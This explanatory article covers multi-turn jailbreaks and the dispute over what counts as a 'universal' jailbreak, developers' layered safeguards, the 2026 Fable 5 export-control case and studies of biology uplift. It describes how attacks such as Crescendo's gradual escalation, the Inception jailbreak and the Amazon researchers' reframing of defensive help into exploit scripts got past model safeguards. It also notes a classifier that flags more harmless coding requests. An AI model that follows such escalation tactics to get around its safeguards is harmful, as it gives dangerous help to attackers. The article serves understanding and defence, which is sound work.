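# Multi-turn jailbreaks and the debate over universal jailbreaks and misuse uplift

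## What a multi-turn jailbreak is, and what counts as universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that bypasses its safeguards, the measures its developer takes to stop it from giving dangerous help. Some jailbreaks need only a single message, while a multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several messages in one conversation, so the attacker can adapt each new message to the model's last answer. Both kinds concern governments as well as engineers, because leading models can now provide a good deal of information about chemistry, biology and breaking into computers, and developers rely on safeguards to keep it from people who would use it to do harm.

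Much of the disagreement over how much a given jailbreak matters is about the word "universal". A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, whereas a narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Laboratories build their public challenges around universal jailbreaks, but they do not all define the term the same way.

### How developers layer their safeguards

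Developers do not rely on any single safeguard. They use refusal training to teach the model to decline dangerous requests, and they add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, also lists monitors that check a model's reasoning before it answers. A company that hosts its own model can also review a customer's past traffic and investigate anyone who repeatedly triggers the classifiers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adds access controls, threat intelligence, rapid response and a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report a weakness) in its plan for models that need stricter protection. Most of these safeguards are unavailable for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the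 developer cannot monitor or block its use.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) outlines how the company builds its classifiers. Staff write down which kinds of content to allow and which to forbid, for example allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generates many sample requests and answers of each kind, and the company trains its classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's messages and another checks the model's answers. According to the accompanying paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the output classifier reassesses the whole answer with each new token (a word or piece of a word) and can stop the answer partway through.

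The layers differ a good deal in strength. Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. With refusal training alone, 86% of them succeeded. Adding classifiers reduced this to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computing. Refusals of harmless requests also rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant. The prompts came from a fixed set, though, whereas people change their approach when they meet a refusal.

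### Why a conversation is harder to judge than a message

The purpose of a dangerous request is usually obvious when the request is a single message, but in a conversation it may be apparent only from the order of the messages, each of which would pass as curiosity on its own.

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft described Crescendo, the best-known early demonstration of a multi-turn jailbreak. The attack opens with a harmless general question and moves in small steps towards the forbidden subject, building on the model's own replies. They compared it to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small favour becomes more likely to agree to a large one. Working by hand, with at most four attempts at each task, they got nearly every chat system of the day to do nearly all of ten forbidden tasks.

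That result is now dated, since it comes from GPT-4, Claude 3 and their contemporaries. Most of the ten tasks also had little to do with mass harm; they included a profane rant, a blog post calling climate change a hoax and a racist manifesto. In two of the ten tasks on Google's Gemini Pro, the model complied but a filter on its output caught the answer. Gradual escalation does not defeat an output filter in the way it defeats refusal training, because the filter checks what the model has written, regardless of how the conversation got there.

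Refusal training has been slow to catch up, partly because multi-turn benchmarks are awkward to build, since each message depends on what the particular model said before. Every benchmark that Russinovich and colleagues knew of in 2024 tested only single messages. *THRD* (2026), which reviews Crescendo and four later methods, still describes safety training as designed mainly for single exchanges. *Attention-Aware GNN-based Input Defense against Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2025) points out that a system also has to recognise an intent spread over several queries while the conversation is still running. Both papers propose their own defences, which gives the researchers some incentive to overstate the problem, but the difficulty is clear. Account monitoring can cover the whole conversation, but often only after the model has answered.

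### Uplift, and the reason for the interest in universal jailbreaks

The danger of a jailbreak depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. A jailbroken model that recites a textbook provides very little uplift. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gives a similar warning about its own jailbreak results in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI counts a jailbreak as successful if the model complies, so the results don't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could follow it.

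Uplift also explains why laboratories single out universal jailbreaks. One answer is not enough to make a weapon, because a harmful project in biology or chemistry involves many steps, each of which raises its own questions. Someone who has to find a new jailbreak for every question will spend a lot of effort and be flagged many times. With one reusable technique, they no longer need to keep finding new ones. Anthropic makes the same argument about cyberattacks, saying that where harm depends on completing several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all.

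The argument is sound within limits, but it assumes a certain kind of harm. It fits a long laboratory project better than a cyberattack in which a single undiscovered flaw might enable most of the damage.

### Four working definitions

Anthropic published the results of a jailbreak bounty in February 2025. Participants received ten forbidden queries and could use any technique to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer them. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if a single technique drew detailed answers to all ten, and no participant found one.

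In a public demonstration that followed, four participants cleared all eight questions about chemical weapons, but Anthropic ruled only one of their jailbreaks universal. Anthropic considered another borderline because the participant had to feed in parts of one answer and rework the prompts for some other questions. The other two did not meet the contest's criteria. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and checked whether enough details matched. An answer therefore counted as "detailed" if it was close to what an unguarded model would have written, which is a reasonable test of whether the safeguards failed but a poor test of uplift.

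OpenAI's bounties are narrower in form. An early one, for its ChatGPT agent, asked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions from a new, empty chat. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the attack not trigger moderation. Both offered $25,000 for a single prompt that succeeded on all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts.

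By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had cut the number of questions to five and no longer listed a prize for using several prompts, though the company might still pay for partial wins at its discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and private and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds covered every prompt, answer and finding, so outsiders cannot easily check how the company applies its definition of a universal jailbreak.

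AISI uses "universal jailbreak" more loosely, to mean a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. When it measures how long an expert takes to find one, it looks for a "high rate" of compliance without giving a figure. FAR.AI's staff call an attack universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber, and they then estimate what it would cost an attacker to find one.

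Requiring a technique to work on all ten questions is much stricter than requiring it to work on three quarters of requests. If a technique works on exactly three quarters of the requests in a large domain, the chance that it works on ten questions drawn at random from that domain is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. With five questions, the chance is about 24%. So a technique that only just meets FAR.AI's threshold would usually fail either bounty, and a shorter list of equally hard questions is easier to pass.

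Suppose a tester finds an approach that takes a dozen messages and adjusts the wording each time to fit the model's replies. The tester gets detailed answers to eight out of ten biology questions, but one of the conversations triggers moderation.

| Test | Universal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ten-question bounty | No | Two questions remain unanswered |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 bounty | No | A dozen messages are not one prompt, two questions remain unanswered, and moderation stepped in |
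| AISI | Probably | The rate of compliance is high, but the answer depends on how many categories the questions span |
| FAR.AI | Yes, if the ten questions are typical of the domain | 80% is more than three quarters |

Even if the tester got the last two answers, the jailbreak might not count as universal. On a plain reading, OpenAI's requirement of one prompt from a clean chat excludes any attack that depends on earlier turns in the conversation. Anthropic allowed any method of attack but gave lower scores to jailbreaks that had to be reworked from question to question, and patient human attackers are best at this kind of constant adjustment. So a fair number of multi-turn jailbreaks may succeed even when nobody is reported to have found a universal one.

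The headline measure in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, and it does not use the word "universal". Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming competitions (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), includes both single-turn and multi-turn attacks in its tests for chemical and biological misuse. The single-attempt figure is easier to compare across models, but it does not show whether one technique would work throughout an attacker's whole project, which the universal tests were meant to show.

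### The objection about partial jailbreaks

When Anthropic published its bounty results in February 2025, Willison wrote that he was disappointed with the goal the company had set. He thought a partial jailbreak, one that worked on only some of the questions, would still demonstrate "concerning gaps" in the protection. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* similarly argues that more limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are dangerous, though less worrying than universal ones.

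The laboratories reply that a narrow jailbreak limits what an attacker can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes this argument while admitting that probably no model can be made fully proof against jailbreaks. If narrow ones will always turn up, a developer needs a way to decide which are urgent. In practice, both companies have conceded part of Willison's point. Anthropic paid all four people who cleared its demonstration, whether or not it judged their jailbreaks universal, and OpenAI reserves some money for partial wins.

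The reply doesn't address the possibility that several narrow jailbreaks, used in turn, might cover a project as well as one universal jailbreak would. A real attacker has no reason to stick to one technique. OpenAI's $10,000 prize for clearing every question with several prompts tested this, but unfortunately it is no longer offered.

### From a yes-or-no test to a scale of severity

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had moved to a graded scheme with three classes of jailbreak. The scheme relies on the idea of a safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks so as to miss fewer harmful ones. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aimed to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work, such as writing exploits, which professional testers do legitimately every day. It aimed to allow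 plainly benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, low-risk and mostly defensive tasks, fell between these, and Anthropic blocked a large fraction of them as its safety margin.

In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak reaches the margin, or sometimes ambiguous territory, but not the core harms. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks some specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. This version has no list of ten questions, so the company's use of "universal" has loosened since 2025.

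These labels have consequences. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June 2026, after a bypass prompted a US export-control order. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, Anthropic had described the bypass as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

In early July the company published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

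- **Capability gain**, or uplift: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Output that speeds up experts scores highest, and output that an expert must first sift for errors scores lower.
- **Breadth**, or universality: how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization**: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
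- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic's example of the highest rating, CJS-4, is a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and its example of CJS-0 is a harmless database-attack exercise like those in common tutorials.

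The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if a single output is serious enough to demand a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. This largely addresses Willison's objection, at least for cyber. The draft does not cover biology or chemistry.

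Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it that month, when the example assumes no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Jailbreaking a present-day model into finding the same flaw would provide no capability gain, because every scanner already detects it, so the severity would fall to CJS-0.

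Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is the right way to measure what it added. But Anthropic counts weaker AI models among those tools, so whenever a rival or open-weight model gains a dangerous capability, jailbreaks that unlock the same capability elsewhere are rated less severe, even though attackers as a whole can do no less than before.

In Anthropic's outline, a jailbreak that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low on ease of weaponization, and one that works on the first or second try scores high. Multi-turn attacks by human experts often take that kind of skill and persistence, so they can be rated less severe than a single pasted prompt that unlocks the same capability. That seems fair as a guide to how many people could carry out the attack, but it is less reassuring if the worry is about a few determined people with time to spare. Automation can also reduce the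 effort required, and Russinovich and colleagues automated Crescendo in the paper that introduced it.

Practitioners have raised other doubts about Anthropic's proposal, which borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a 0-to-10 rating for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that the proposal may inherit the faults of CVSS. Its four axes ignore where the model is running, so a jailbreak gets the same score in a customer-service chatbot as in an agent with control over a company's live systems. The newsletter also objects that the companies whose models are scored would own the scale, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a long-standing software security organisation, maintain it. The idea has since spread to the large AI developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, rather than to a group like OWASP. *New framework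 grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported the Forum's CVSS-style proposal in November 2026.

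## The main positions, and the Fable 5 case that divided them

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had used, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US Department of Commerce put the two models under export controls after learning of a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers. The controls lasted until 30 June. Anthropic classes the jailbreak as minor, but at least one US official thought it very serious, so the case became a dispute about how severe a jailbreak must be to justify action.

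### The Amazon report and the suspension

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic shared their report privately with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but gave ordinary defensive help with it. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts for testing repairs, which took several manual steps. In Anthropic's slightly different account, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Both accounts may describe the same thing, since a script that checks a repair often has to trigger the original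 flaw.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other laboratories. Bessent had been worried for some time, and in April he had met the heads of the largest banks to discuss the risks from Anthropic's Mythos, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*.

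*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* recounts several tense calls that followed between officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026) printed the letter's central passage, which required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

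### The government's reasons

The letter gave a legal basis, but Anthropic complained that it gave no specific details of the security concern. HEAL Security reported that the department relied partly on a rule that lets it require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military-intelligence users abroad. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters named China and Russia among the countries that concerned Washington. Under such a rule, officials have to judge the risk but can act before anyone does harm.

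An unnamed senior official gave a harsher account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Administration officials also told the broadcaster that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. This claim is far more serious than anything Moussouris or Anthropic described, and the officials gave no evidence for it. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. A week after the order, however, President Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", as Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026)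 reported.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that handles export controls, took questions from a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handles such assessments. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials thought the model so dangerous that even strong safeguards left too much risk, but Kessler did not make that argument.

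### Weaker models, and the price of the fix

Anthropic's main defence was that, in its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, but Moussouris, who told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her, also thinks other leading models would find the same bugs.

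The comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the same technique might have produced on harder code, where Fable 5's extra ability could have mattered. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models and reached only into the safety margin.

Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

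Lutnick then withdrew the controls. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. DW cited a letter in which he said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A group of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before.

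### Anthropic and OpenAI: making universal jailbreaks rare and costly

Anthropic set out its general position on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company doubts that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is possible today and expects that someone will eventually find a universal one. It therefore tries to make any jailbreak either narrow or very hard to produce, and relies on monitoring to detect and shut down the ones that succeed. To support that monitoring, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which some customers dislike. Before the launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

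OpenAI appears to hold a similar view. Its bounties focus on universal jailbreaks and now run continuously, and it would have little reason to keep paying people to look for more if it believed it had solved the problem.

Anthropic's most persuasive argument for this position was that if a single narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in a standard that its own products can meet, but its claim about safeguards looks right, and none of its critics has pointed to a model without narrow jailbreaks.

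The position depends on finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly, and the record on that is mixed. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days of the order, although Fable 5 was offline the whole time. In an earlier case, CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, described a multi-turn jailbreak called Inception that worked with nearly identical wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek. The researcher who found it reported it to Anthropic, which marked it "resolved". iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the researcher's own article in IEEE Spectrum, says that Claude was still vulnerable to the same prompts when the researcher tried again a few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation. If that is accurate, a company can mark a report as resolved without fixing the vulnerability.

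### Security researchers: planning for the attacker who gets through

Many security researchers accept that jailbreaks are taking more effort but would not rely on keeping every attacker out. Xander Davies of AISI has some of the best evidence for this view. His team had worked with most of the leading laboratories for two years, and in *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that every leading model it tested remained vulnerable to universal jailbreaks. This is more worrying than if the team had only drawn out rude or embarrassing answers.

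The same talk also partly supports the laboratories. Davies found that some models had become much harder to break within six months, and he credited engineering work on their safeguards rather than a general increase in their intelligence. He gave the talk in 2025, before Fable 5 existed, so it cannot show whether the newest safeguards would hold against his team.

The evidence about Fable 5 itself is thinner. Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, said flatly in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that people had got around its restriction on cyberattacks within days. Soon after the launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have drawn harmful cybersecurity and chemistry material from the model, and he published what he described as its hidden instructions. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts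 Alleged Bypass* reported Anthropic's reply that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Anthropic also did not confirm that the instructions were genuine.

Pliny and Anthropic could both be describing the same answers correctly. Someone who breaks models for sport counts any answer the model was supposed to refuse as a success. Anthropic measures the damage by how much the answer reveals of the material it most wants to protect. What the answers are called matters less to a security planner, who has to prepare for someone eventually reaching that material.

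The reasoning is familiar from the rest of computer security. Organisations assume that some intruders will get past the outer defences, since an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, so they also try to limit what an intruder can do next. Applied to AI models, this means spending more on measures that still work after a jailbreak, such as monitoring accounts and repairing vulnerable software before anyone exploits it. Repair works especially well in cybersecurity because an exploit is useless once everyone has fixed the flaw it targets. Biology has no equally fast remedy, so preventing misuse there depends more on the model's safeguards.

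### Moussouris and other sceptics about the harm

Moussouris doubts that the Amazon researchers found a jailbreak. In her view, they asked for defensive help and the model gave it, as intended. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argues that removing the model's ability to help with this would make it worse at repairing software. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings justified (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Turner reported in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* that more than 50 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Moussouris, most of them had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures tell us more about how much they valued the models than about their opinion of the evidence.

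She also objected to the fix. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that defenders' daily work consists of the routine coding and debugging that now sets off more false alarms. When the classifier flags a request, organisations that will never qualify for Mythos 5 have to use a weaker model. She thinks every American developer is now under pressure to adopt similarly sensitive safeguards to avoid an order of its own, while attackers continue to use foreign and open-weight models. She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs.

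The claim that weaker models can find the same bugs is in some tension with the claim that defenders badly need Fable 5. If weaker models can find the bugs, defenders lose little when Fable 5 hands those tasks to Opus 4.8. If defenders need Fable 5 because it can find bugs that other models miss, an attacker who gets the same help also gains something. Moussouris can reply that the tasks in Amazon's report were easy and that defenders have harder ones to do. But then whether the technique is safe depends on how it performs on hard tasks, which the report's examples cannot show.

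Her better argument, which Fortune (2026) reported, is that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using the technique. That may well be true of software, where a defender who finds a bug first can fix it. The argument is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, where a dangerous answer has fewer legitimate users and does not lead to a patch.

The content of many published jailbreaks gives sceptics some support. The researcher behind Inception found seven in all, which produced recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on enriching uranium. Anyone can find out how to make a petrol bomb without a language model, and enriching uranium takes an industrial plant as well as advice. It is harder to tell whether jailbreaks are of similarly little help in biology, and finding out requires trials with people rather than a reading of transcripts.

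### Early intervention, and a floor for every developer

Advocates of early intervention point out that nobody can immediately judge how severe a jailbreak is. In June there was no agreed severity scale, and Anthropic described the model behind Fable 5's safeguards as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that gave full access to that model would have been serious. Advocates think a few weeks' delay for the company and its customers is less harmful than acting too late, because officials cannot take back what attackers have already learned.

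This is a reasonable argument for having the power to intervene, but a weaker defence of how officials used that power in June. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had already checked that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do what the report described. Government testers could have repeated that check quickly, and after a short delay they might have seen how little the reported answers added.

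Much of the criticism in Congress was about procedure. A letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. He expected more rules on model releases but pointed for now to a voluntary scheme, under which developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release. He noted that companies that stay out of the scheme know his agency has "tools at our disposal". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent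 process set out in statute.

FAR.AI makes a different case for common rules. An attacker refused by one model will probably try another, so safety across the industry depends on the weakest leading model available to attackers. In FAR.AI's tests, published in July, the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, and Fable 5 was one of two models that withstood the attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore includes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should be able to withstand using only defences that other developers already run. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. Meeting the standard does not certify that a model is secure.

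If FAR.AI is right about how attackers choose models, the June order was poorly targeted. It removed one of the better-defended models and left weaker ones on sale, even though Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about all of them. A common minimum standard would avoid that mistake, but it would do much less about open-weight models or those from foreign developers with no interest in American contracts. Moussouris expects attackers to use these models.

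### The two questions that divide them

Almost nobody in this dispute claims that a model can be made perfectly robust. The disagreement is about two other questions. The first is how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond what they could already get elsewhere. Moussouris and the officials quoted by Fox Business gave opposite answers to this question about the same research. The second is how far developers can stop patient attackers by making a working jailbreak take so much time and effort to find that most attackers give up or get caught first. People who think that jailbreaks help attackers a great deal, and that patient attackers usually succeed, have good reason to want governments to act early.

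## Whether a jailbroken model gives real help towards mass harm

A jailbroken model's forbidden answer may be wrong or unusable, and even a usable answer may provide no uplift. Arguments about jailbreaks often treat forbidden answers, usable answers and uplift as the same thing, partly because forbidden answers are much easier to count. Measuring uplift requires volunteers, a control group and, in biology, a working laboratory.

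Two groups of researchers published studies of this kind in February 2026. Both gave language models to people with little biology training, and their results look contradictory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no protocols or human guidance, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant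 ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers broke four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that models modestly reduce the chance of success, to 2.62.

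So the trial is better evidence against a dramatic effect than for no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial approximates what someone could have gained in mid-2025 from a jailbreak that got past those classifiers, took no time and carried no risk of a ban. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to find the premises and the materials. But a determined attacker would probably try harder than the participants, who could work only during study hours. Of the participants who had models, 40% never uploaded a photograph.

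### A larger effect at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used only computer-based tasks. Its 57 participants answered difficult biology questions and worked on design and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between having access to language models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one task under one condition.

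Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give for that figure is for an odds ratio. The effect is still large, though novices with models were wrong about five times in six.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. Virologists who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI scored 22%, so the questions were hard even for experts. The models often did better by themselves than the novices did with them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

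The advantage disappeared on one long virology problem, where the group without models scored 58% and the group with them scored 53%. Everyone had received the key research paper for that problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the need to search for it. Some refusals and an instruction missing from the participants' prompt make the result hard to interpret. But if they are right, part of the uplift elsewhere came from models helping people find the right source, and that help matters less to someone who already knows the literature.

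The study's most alarming figure is the 89.6% of participants with models who, according to the abstract, reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information (information with both legitimate and harmful uses) despite safeguards. The main text makes the weaker claim that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. Language models coded this from what participants had written, so a person who never mentioned safeguards could count the same as one who easily got past them. The participants were also answering test questions, which look less suspicious than a request for help with a weapon. Only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under a stricter safety designation than its earlier models. The figure is decent evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom hindered people asking hard biology questions, but it does not measure how difficult those models were to jailbreak.

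### Why the novices did better on screen than in the laboratory

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and that text conveys badly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), concludes that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks, and that practical skill remains a substantial barrier. Both groups of Hong's participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which gives this view some support.

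The two studies also measured success differently. Zhang's participants got credit for each correct answer, whereas Hong's had to succeed at three difficult tasks, one of which they could not attempt until they had passed another. A model that makes each step somewhat easier can raise the average score a good deal while nearly everyone still fails to complete all the steps.

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND offered another explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task in Hong's trial. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments, a purely computational problem. By the original count, 56 people in the group with models had requested the correct fragments, but only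 12 went on to succeed, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

Many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong fragments, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right fragments and a method that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. The true figure for practical skill may be lower, because people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, but bad advice from the models clearly took away some participants' chance to succeed.

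SecureBio has a position in this debate. Its staff helped write Zhang's study, and Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. One of Hong's own results supports their argument. Cell culture was supposed to be difficult because people learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it.

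### Whether a jailbreak spoils the answer

If mistakes by the models held novices back, a jailbreak that caused more mistakes would hold them back further. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun, Zhang and Tramèr tested whether jailbreaks make models less accurate. Bomb-making instructions are hard to grade rigorously, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke the models. Every jailbreak they tried got the models to answer mathematics questions again, but accuracy fell, by up to 92%.

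That worst case came from one of eight methods, and an attacker can choose a better one. Some jailbreaks must preserve much of the quality of a model's answers, because at least one person got past the grader in Anthropic's 2025 demonstration. Newer models may also lose less quality when jailbroken. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 cope much better with badly written prompts than those from mid-2025. If part of the loss comes from a jailbreak's contorted wording, the loss should have shrunk, but this is a guess until someone repeats the 2025 experiment on current models.

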